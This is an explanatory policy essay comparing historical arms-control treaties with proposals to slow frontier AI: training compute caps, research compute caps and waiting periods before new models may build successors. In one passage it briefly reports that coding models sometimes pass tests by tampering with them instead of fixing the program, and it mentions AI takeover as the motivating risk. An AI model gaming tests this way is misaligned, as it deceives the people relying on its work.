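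Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I. The superpowers had discussed a missile freeze in 1964 but failed to agree, partly because the United States wanted inspections that the Soviet Union rejected. By 1972 they could count launchers from space. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the limit became possible because the military version of the technology had separated from the civilian one. American satellites could already see Soviet launch sites in 1962, but nuclear missiles and civilian space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads, and they became easy to tell apart only after the missiles moved into underground silos.

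Two cases fit the theory less well. One is the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments signed even though monitoring was too weak to deter cheating. The theory predicts no agreement under those conditions. The United States had already decided that it did not need biological weapons, so it risked little by signing. The theory better predicts what happened after the signing.

MIRVs, which are missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads, are a more serious problem for the view that limits succeed when violations are easy to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union could detect each other's flight tests without inspectors, yet they failed to agree on a ban. Coe and Vaynman argue that wanting military superiority does not by itself rule out a deal, because a government should still prefer the cheapest way to get it. But the Nixon White House saw MIRVs as the cheap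 way. The ability to detect violations made limits possible in many of these cases, but governments still had to want them.

### Military value, mutual vulnerability and politics at home

Scharre and Lamberth think a weapon's military value matters most to whether a ban succeeds. Nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical ones, but governments have kept them because nothing else does the same job. Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1139, but they were in widespread use within decades because they let a barely trained commoner kill a knight.

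The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that hostile governments will not limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The Soviet biological programme supports the first claim. The INF Treaty counts against both, since Moscow destroyed its best intermediate-range missiles and Washington eventually withdrew over a Russian violation.

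Scharre and Lamberth also describe how Japan's government gave up guns, a valuable weapon, for about 250 years. In 1607 the country's new rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city. They approved almost no orders except their own and paid the gunsmiths salaries whether or not they made guns. Gun design stagnated. This account relies heavily on the writer Noel Perrin, whom some historians accuse of exaggerating how far Japan gave up guns. If it is broadly right, the policy worked because one government controlled every gunsmith and faced no foreign enemy with better guns. When American warships arrived in 1853 with 64-pound cannon, Japan's coastal guns were over 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds.

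Another explanation is mutual vulnerability. If each side is sure it could retaliate after any attack, it can accept limits without feeling exposed, and it has a reason to limit weapons that would threaten this balance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* calls this arms control for "stability". This explanation fits the ABM Treaty, which the superpowers signed when both had large missile forces. But Bonin (2016), in *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind*, studied pairs of nuclear-armed rivals since 1949 and argued that a balance of forces is not enough, because arms control also depends on how hostile the rivals are and whether they think about nuclear weapons in similar ways. India and Pakistan have roughly equal arsenals but have agreed on little beyond confidence-building measures.

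Domestic politics best explains the timing of the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union made its large concessions only under Gorbachev, who wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders also came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can make an agreement possible. Rivals that expect deception may then risk a treaty with intensive inspections, which is roughly what happened in 1987.

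A weapon's military value best explains whether governments will consider giving it up, but how easily it can be observed better explains what the resulting agreement covers. Neither factor explains why Moscow accepted a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1987 after refusing one in 1983.

### The nearest AI equivalents

A cap on training compute is the closest match to the limit on battleship tonnage, although compute is a weaker guide to a model's capability than tonnage was to a ship's power. A cap on research compute also sets a ceiling, but on how a company uses its chips, which is harder to see than how many it has.

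A pause on large training runs resembles a ban on nuclear or missile tests, since it forbids a step developers need to make progress. But a training run is harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which shakes the ground, because the building where it happens may look the same when it is serving customers. A company's use of a finished model in its own research, which a waiting period would forbid, is even less visible.

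A class ban for AI would prohibit systems with a particular dangerous ability. Finke suggests systems that can copy themselves without human help, carry out cyberattacks above some level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. Such a ban would target the danger directly, but Finke notes that nobody has a definition of these abilities that would hold up against a developer trying to get around it. The bans on laser and chemical weapons rely on a weapon's purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose.

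Licensing governs companies within one country, so none of the treaties is a close match. The nearest precedent is the Tokugawa system, in which gunsmiths needed permission for each order.

AI meets some of the conditions that helped earlier limits succeed. There are few leading developers, and they depend on large data centres full of specialised chips. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments could observe or control this hardware, but warn that algorithmic progress may weaken that control.

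AI also lacks other conditions that successful limits had in common. Its enormous military and commercial value makes it much more like nuclear weapons than like blinding lasers. There is also no clear line between what a ban would cover and what it would allow. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" is far vaguer than "no gas", and that a country could update its software as soon as inspectors left.

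Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail. They studied 29 cases covering 24 military technologies, some in more than one period. Prospects for agreement were worst for technologies that armies and industries use widely and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Governments reached an agreement in only one of the five such cases, the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in this group, which they call the "dead zone", and suggest that governments regulate how others behave with AI instead of what they possess. Péczeli (2024) similarly thinks that arms control can manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development.

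Vaynman and Volpe's evidence applies less directly to limits on computing, because they left out components such as microprocessors on the grounds that a chip is not a weapon by itself. They add that no international agreement has limited the technologies they left out, but also that governments had little reason to want one. The study is therefore a strong warning about inspecting AI software but offers much less evidence about counting chips.

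The hardest condition to meet may be that building takes long enough for rivals to notice and respond. A battleship took years to build. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A company that already has the chips need not build anything. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such speed raises the chance that a secret effort succeeds before anyone reacts, so monitoring would have to catch nearly every attempt, and do so inside buildings that hold a company's most valuable secrets.

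That last difficulty is smaller within one country. A government inspecting its own companies does not expose military secrets to an enemy, although the companies would still worry about leaks to competitors. It can also demand records and punish companies that provide false ones, which neither superpower could do to the other.

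## Caps on the computing power used to train a model

A training compute cap bans any training run that uses more than a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). It differs from a compute threshold, which only marks the point where legal duties begin. A company that meets those duties can still train as large a model as it can afford. A cap would directly restrict the leading companies because they do the largest training runs.

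Developers can estimate a model's training compute in advance, and large amounts of compute require specialised chips. Limiting what the model can do would be better, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal, would have used a compute cap to enforce a moratorium on the most advanced AI, but warned that more efficient algorithms could make the cap unworkable.

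### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, a threat to human survival. Their draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of a coalition open to every country. It sets these limits:

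| Computing used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer hands over its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

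Post-training is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of general data. The limit on post-training also covers models that companies trained before the agreement. Some of these models are free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them but could try to stop anyone from improving them much.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low to allow for improvements in algorithms. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute in 2023, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Leading companies could keep running their existing models, much as Britain kept the battlecruiser Hood under the Washington treaty, but they could not train successors on the same scale.

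The limits on chips make the cap enforceable. Within 120 days, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a developer with an unregistered cluster could not easily break the cap.

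Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The United States and China could limit yearly chip production as well, so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to turn them off.

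Finally, the draft restricts research that would make the cap less effective.

### How fast a fixed cap would erode

How much models would improve under a cap, as Finke expects, depends on how fast data and algorithms get better. Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a developer limited to C FLOP can match a model that once took

C × gᵗ

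*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table applies these estimates, with 10 as a middle value, to a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10²⁵ FLOP can match after one year | After two years | Time to make up for a hundredfold cut in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 2 years |
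| 60 times | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ | 13 months |

The last column matters for the MIRI draft because the draft's cap is far below the size of today's largest training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts those runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the cap. Companies that obeyed the cap would need about four years at the slowest rate, or little more than a year at the fastest, to train a new model as good as today's best. By then, anyone with 10²² FLOP could train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, without needing an inspector's approval.

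A cap on training compute can still slow the leading companies even as better algorithms and data erode it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 each year. If algorithms and data add a factor of three, the combined effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 12 each year, and a fixed cap would reduce that to three. On a logarithmic scale, the cap removes a little over half of the growth. If algorithms and data add a factor of 60, it removes only about a quarter.

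### Why the estimates of progress differ so much

The estimate of three comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and left out post-training. The estimate of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covered 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. The analysis tracked how the smallest amount of compute used to reach each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks fell over time. The weighted average was a 57-fold fall per year, and the median was 16-fold.

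The results for individual scores ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader said this spread suggested the method was unreliable, and blamed two inefficient models for the high average. Without those models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the objection about the two models but still thought the spread was a problem. The reader also predicted that the compute needed to match one leading Chinese model would fall by a factor of about 13 within a year, but expected this kind of measurement to overstate real progress.

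Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It also reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the study by Ho and colleagues assumed every company had equally good algorithms and data, and so could have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times.

The MIRI estimate measures how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up is faster than advancing the frontier, partly because developers can distill larger models into smaller ones. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early small language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. However, distillation does not by itself produce a model better than the one it copies.

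The figure of 60 probably overstates how fast the leading companies could advance under a cap, since nobody would be training larger models for them to learn from. Under the MIRI draft, companies might match today's best models fairly quickly, because they could still use those models to train new ones, but surpassing them would take longer.

### Whether better algorithms depend on more compute

All these estimates come from years when training runs were growing quickly. If better algorithms help mainly in large training runs, a cap would also slow algorithmic progress, and would lose its effect more slowly than past rates suggest.

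Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of up to 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They removed recent improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements made training only about eight times as efficient. They included the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

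They then compared the Transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM, at different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. Epoch AI reports that, in the study, an LSTM needed about 6 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training runs of 2023. They attributed 88% of the gain in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer and to a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which help more in larger training runs.

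Much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have been a few old ideas yielding larger gains as companies spent more on compute. Forethought calculates from the study's figures that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The smaller figure is equivalent to about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would, after one year, match only what 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP could achieve when the cap began, and a hundredfold cut in compute would take about seven years to make up.

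There are good reasons not to rely on that number. The experiments used far less compute than any frontier model, and Epoch AI points out that the results for 2023 come from extrapolating the measured trend across five orders of magnitude. The study also stops at 2023 and did not test better data or post-training, which have produced many recent gains. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind today's reasoning models, probably also works better at scale, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

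Data may be the larger gap in a limit on training compute, because companies can keep improving their data without exceeding the limit. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 article by Patel and Han, compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the more recent OLMo-2 with improvements in public training data over a similar period. The data had improved more than the design, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design hardly mattered.

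*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated how much compute researchers had needed to invent 36 techniques used in two leading open models. They could have invented about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below even the MIRI draft's limit for unmonitored training. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

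Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, so the true totals, including failed attempts, were higher. Among techniques that needed significant compute, the amount used also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a typical such technique will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But that total covers all of a project's experiments, while the MIRI cap applies to each training run, so a company could still do many runs below the cap.

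These findings are compatible, because an idea can take little compute to discover but a lot to produce large gains. Under a cap, researchers could still invent an architecture like the Transformer, but its advantage would stop growing once training runs reached the limit. They might also overlook it, since a method that works best at scale can look unimpressive in a small test.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with about 31 million hours on faster chips for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek needed less chip time because it used better algorithms, but the most useful ones work best in large training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats the model as evidence that even the strictest limits on hardware would not stop language models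 from improving.

For the leading companies, the lower half of Barnett's range therefore looks more plausible than the upper half. A cap would probably slow them substantially for the first few years, but there is too little evidence on data and post-training to rule out its effect fading much faster.

### Ways to improve a model without a larger training run

Running a model for longer does not count towards a training cap. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to models that reason at length before answering improved performance about as much as using ten times more training compute. The MIRI draft deliberately allows companies to keep running existing models, and they could use those models to look for better algorithms. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

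Scher and colleagues accepted this risk because, as of August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. That judgement is out of date, since models now do a growing share of the research at the leading companies. A government that adopted the draft today would probably have to restrict what models are used for as well as how companies train them.

A company could also get around a cap through post-training. Epoch AI lists research from 2023 in which a single post-training technique usually improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. The MIRI draft limits each post-training run to 10²³ FLOP, but a company could train the same model repeatedly. A hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP would add up to almost 10²⁴ without needing approval. The draft could close this gap by counting all the compute ever used to train a model, although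 inspectors would then need a reliable history of each model.

Developers could also spread one training run across many small sites. If they worked together perfectly, 24 clusters of 16 H100s could do in a month what one such cluster does in two years. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that work together as a single cluster, but it would be hard to detect. The draft also limits the memory of unregistered clusters to make this kind of training harder. If that fails, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. This route matters more for secret projects than for the leading companies, whose data centres governments already know about.

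### Lowering the cap and acting early

Defenders of caps accept that a fixed limit would become less effective as algorithms improve, and the MIRI draft lets the coalition change it. The head of the coalition's technical body could lower the limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Either country could therefore block a lasting reduction meant to offset better algorithms.

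A falling cap also has a practical limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the largest cluster allowed to go unregistered would have to shrink from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues call undesirable even if it were possible.

Another reply is that governments should act before anyone trains a model dangerous enough to require limits on its use. Barnett argues that nobody could later prove that every copy of such a model was gone. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, and developers make many copies during normal training. Chips are also spreading to more countries, and algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Because nobody can tell in advance when control will become impossible, Barnett recommends that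 governments track chips and develop ways to monitor them now, even if they never impose a cap.

These preparations would be much less burdensome than a cap, but they would not slow the leading companies. An early cap is harder to justify, because governments would have to give up the benefits of better models before the danger was clear. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and propose reaching the agreement in stages.

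### Restricting research

The MIRI draft's main answer to erosion is to restrict the research that causes it. It covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
- methods for training a model across scattered sites or getting around the cap
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

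A coalition office would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Countries could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Each country would set up an agency to advise researchers and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

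Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary. They worry about sudden drops in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, as well as the steady decline. Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. A new approach to AI might need far less compute than today's methods. Barnett thinks governments would need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

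Forethought's analysis makes this less certain. If most improvements depend on scale, a cap alone would stay effective for longer, and governments would have less reason to restrict research. The analysis also suggests that restricting research without a cap would work poorly, because larger training runs make good ideas more valuable and easier to spot.

Enforcement might be easier than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many more understand the basics.

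The restrictions would also affect much more than superintelligence research. The draft allows research on specific applications such as drug discovery, but a method developed for one purpose is often useful for many others. The Transformer, for example, was first developed to translate languages. An official reviewing a proposal for that research in 2017 would have had little reason to ban it, and an official cautious enough to ban it would have blocked a great deal of harmless science. Restrictions on chip design could also slow scientific computing unrelated to AI.

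American law has a precedent for restricting what researchers can publish. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this "born secret" rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. A ban on publishing AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field, most of which developed in universities and private companies.

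Scher and colleagues also concede that a government could abuse the power to monitor researchers and data centres. They argue that an uncontrolled race is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence could realistically be developed while the agreement is in force.

Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting research funding and publication, which would be less intrusive than monitoring laboratories. But the leading companies fund their own research and already keep many of their methods secret, so restrictions on publication would mainly slow universities and less advanced developers who learn from open work. To slow the leading companies, a government would have to limit their private research.

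## Limits on AI research inside the leading companies

Until 2026, most proposals for slowing AI focused on the training run and paid less attention to the research that determines how good the resulting model will be. A company could once speed up that research only by hiring more people or buying more chips for experiments. AI models now do enough of the research that a company can improve its models faster without a bigger training run or staff.

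More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of their AI researchers, signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Lifland and colleagues favour slowing down and belong to the AI Futures Project, which is known for forecasting very fast AI progress. Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier capability gains without necessarily halting them. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means" as policy.

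Two proposals are now specific enough to assess: a cap on research compute, and a waiting period before a new model may help build more capable ones. Both would restrict the leading companies most, because those companies have the most research compute and the best models for doing research.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic said in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That share is a poor measure of progress, since a company can write far more code without learning much more. Anthropic gave a better measure in a September post on the pace of AI development, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

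METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated Anthropic from inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, until late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

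The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not apply to messier work.

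According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the material METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot check that evidence. METR's published estimates all show some acceleration, but METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

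METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the methods that get more out of that compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
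2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour when the supply of chips for experiments is unchanged. Speeding up progress 2 to 3 times then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra therefore puts the labour gain needed today at perhaps ten times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times, although people are not reliable judges of their own productivity.

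Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. A company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips speed up progress too. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour supplies 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiments also use compute, and growth in that compute could still have contributed. Tadepalli's argument is based on what Anthropic had reason to do, and confirming it would require figures on how the company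 actually divided its chips.

The disagreement affects which limit would work better. If most of the acceleration comes from better AI researchers, holding back the newest models should slow it. If much of it comes from the chips those researchers use, a cap on research compute would have more effect, and Tadepalli favours such a cap.

Anthropic no longer disputes that the acceleration is important. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches, or the company expects it to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Cotra read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

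### Capping the share of compute that goes to research

A cap on research compute requires someone to know what a company's chips are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose building that knowledge first and then using it to set a limit:

1. **Log.** The company records every job on its chips in one database, including who ran it, on what type of chip and for how long. For work that AI agents do, the records also link each agent to the research jobs it started.
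2. **Classify.** AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its compute was idle.
3. **Disclose.** The company publishes the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
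4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.
5. **Cap.** The company moves compute to other uses until the capabilities share is below the limit.

Dean and Larsen call the first four steps "verified compute allocation disclosures" and want companies to publish these disclosures where false statements carry a penalty. They would start with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers, and later use financial disclosures or a dedicated law.

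Their example shows how far the split might have to move. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a particular company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company also trains on | 2% | About 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
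| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute taken from capabilities research goes to customers, so the company would keep using its chips and could earn more from them. This makes a research cap easier to bear than an order to switch chips off. It also means the cap alone does not guarantee much more safety research.

Larsen and Dean (2026) introduced the same proposal on the AI Futures Project's blog. They roughly estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid self-improvement by AI) by about a year. They thought a year was "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over, and wanted governments to use that time to negotiate something more durable, such as MIRI's draft agreement.

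Simple arithmetic makes a delay on that scale believable. Going from 64% to 15% leaves a company with less than a quarter of its research compute. In Tadepalli's formula, that cuts software progress roughly in half if people do all the research, because their labour does not depend on chips. If AI models do all of it and run on the same capped chips, labour falls along with compute, and progress drops to less than a quarter its former rate. The cap would therefore have more effect as AI took over more of the research.

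A fixed percentage would not limit research for long, however. If a company's total compute tripled every year, then after about 16 months 15% of the total would be more compute than the original 64%. Serving more customers could shorten that time by bringing in money for more chips. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete. A one-time cut in the research share does not change how fast compute grows afterwards, so on this model the cap would delay progress and then let it return to its earlier pace. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage to keep progress slow.

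That model assumes that better algorithms depend on experiments, and therefore on chips. If AI researchers could make large discoveries with few experiments, a cap would slow research less. The studies of algorithmic progress under training caps also left this uncertain.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, presents an economic model of a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute from customers early on and spending it on safety research cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Among the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the probability by no more than one additional percentage point. In Dean and Larsen's example, compute instead moves from research to customers.

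Gan's result shows that a company could do much more safety research without slowing its capability gains at all. A government that wants slower gains therefore has to limit capabilities research directly and cannot rely on requiring a minimum amount of safety research. The result does not show that slowing research is pointless, because the regulator in the model may not delay any capability beyond a deadline, which rules out long slowdowns.

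### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as compute used for anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and any use of AI that supports this work. They admit that the term is hard to define precisely.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set two requirements for the definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies relabel their work to avoid the restrictions, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply it. They exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development. Counting everything an AI company does would be simpler, but they want companies to be free to use their remaining compute on safety,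 and they argue that serving outside customers spreads both the power of AI and knowledge of what it can do. They would drop the exemptions if auditors found them too hard to judge.

In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Applying that rule to some common kinds of safety research shows what it would cost:

- **Stopping a coding model from cheating.** Models sometimes pass a test by tampering with it instead of fixing the program. Training them not to do this makes them more trustworthy, but also better at programming, so it would count as capabilities research.
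- **Testing for dangerous abilities.** A test of whether a finished model can attack a network is safety work. If researchers use the same test to choose between two training methods, it helps them build a stronger model. The computing job may look identical in both cases, so an auditor would need to know what the researchers did with the result.
- **Studying a model's internal workings.** Research that only looks for signs of deception could qualify as narrow safety work. The same tools might also show why a training run is going badly, and fixing that would improve capabilities.
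- **Monitoring AI agents.** Running a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by customers would not count. Training a more capable general model to act as the monitor would, even if the company never sold it.

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback supports counting a broad range of research toward the limits. Researchers developed this method, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI systems do what people want. It then helped turn language models into the chatbots that made AI companies rich. A rule that exempted all research with a safety purpose would have exempted this work.

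The drawback is that safety work which also makes models stronger would compete for the same 15% as work meant only to make them stronger. Managers would have a reason to cut the safety project first, because its expected commercial return is smaller. They might also favour safety research that no product team could use, although the methods that product teams adopt are often the ones that make real systems safer.

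Lifland and colleagues had suggested a way around this in August. A company would have to give at least 70% of its compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. It would also have to publish almost all the code and results from the safety research. Because rivals could read them, the company would have little to gain from disguising its best ideas as safety work, and auditors would not have to judge whether the research also improved capabilities. But any capability gains from the published work would also reach the companies behind the leaders, so the rule would reduce improvement at the front while increasing the spread of capabilities.

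### Waiting periods for new models

A waiting period limits which models a company may use for AI research, without restricting its compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed one in a November 30 follow-up to his September essay on slowing AI (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

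Amodei aims to stop short of full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. AI companies have long used models for smaller tasks, such as writing code to filter training data, and Amodei wants a principled line between such tasks and full self-improvement. The wait sets that line by giving people two or three months to study a new model before it can influence the next one, whatever the task.

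Working out how much a wait slows research is fairly simple. Researchers do not stop during the wait, but carry on with the previous model. If the new model would let them work s times as fast, a wait of W days costs them about

W × (1 − 1/s) days

A 75-day wait for a model that doubles the speed of research sets research back by about 37 days. If the new model makes research only 10% faster, the same wait sets it back by about a week. But these small setbacks can add up if every improvement has to wait, and the setback from each wait grows as models take over more of the research.

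*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects in more detail. In its median estimates, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The distributions around these medians are wide.

The estimates depend on the favourable assumptions that the rule takes effect in January 2027, before most of the expected acceleration, and that it covers every incremental improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models that are significantly more capable, so someone would have to decide when a series of small updates had become a new model. If companies could use each small update immediately, the delay would be shorter. Lifland welcomed the idea but wanted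 a longer wait. In August, he and his colleagues had suggested letting companies use only models that had finished training about nine months earlier.

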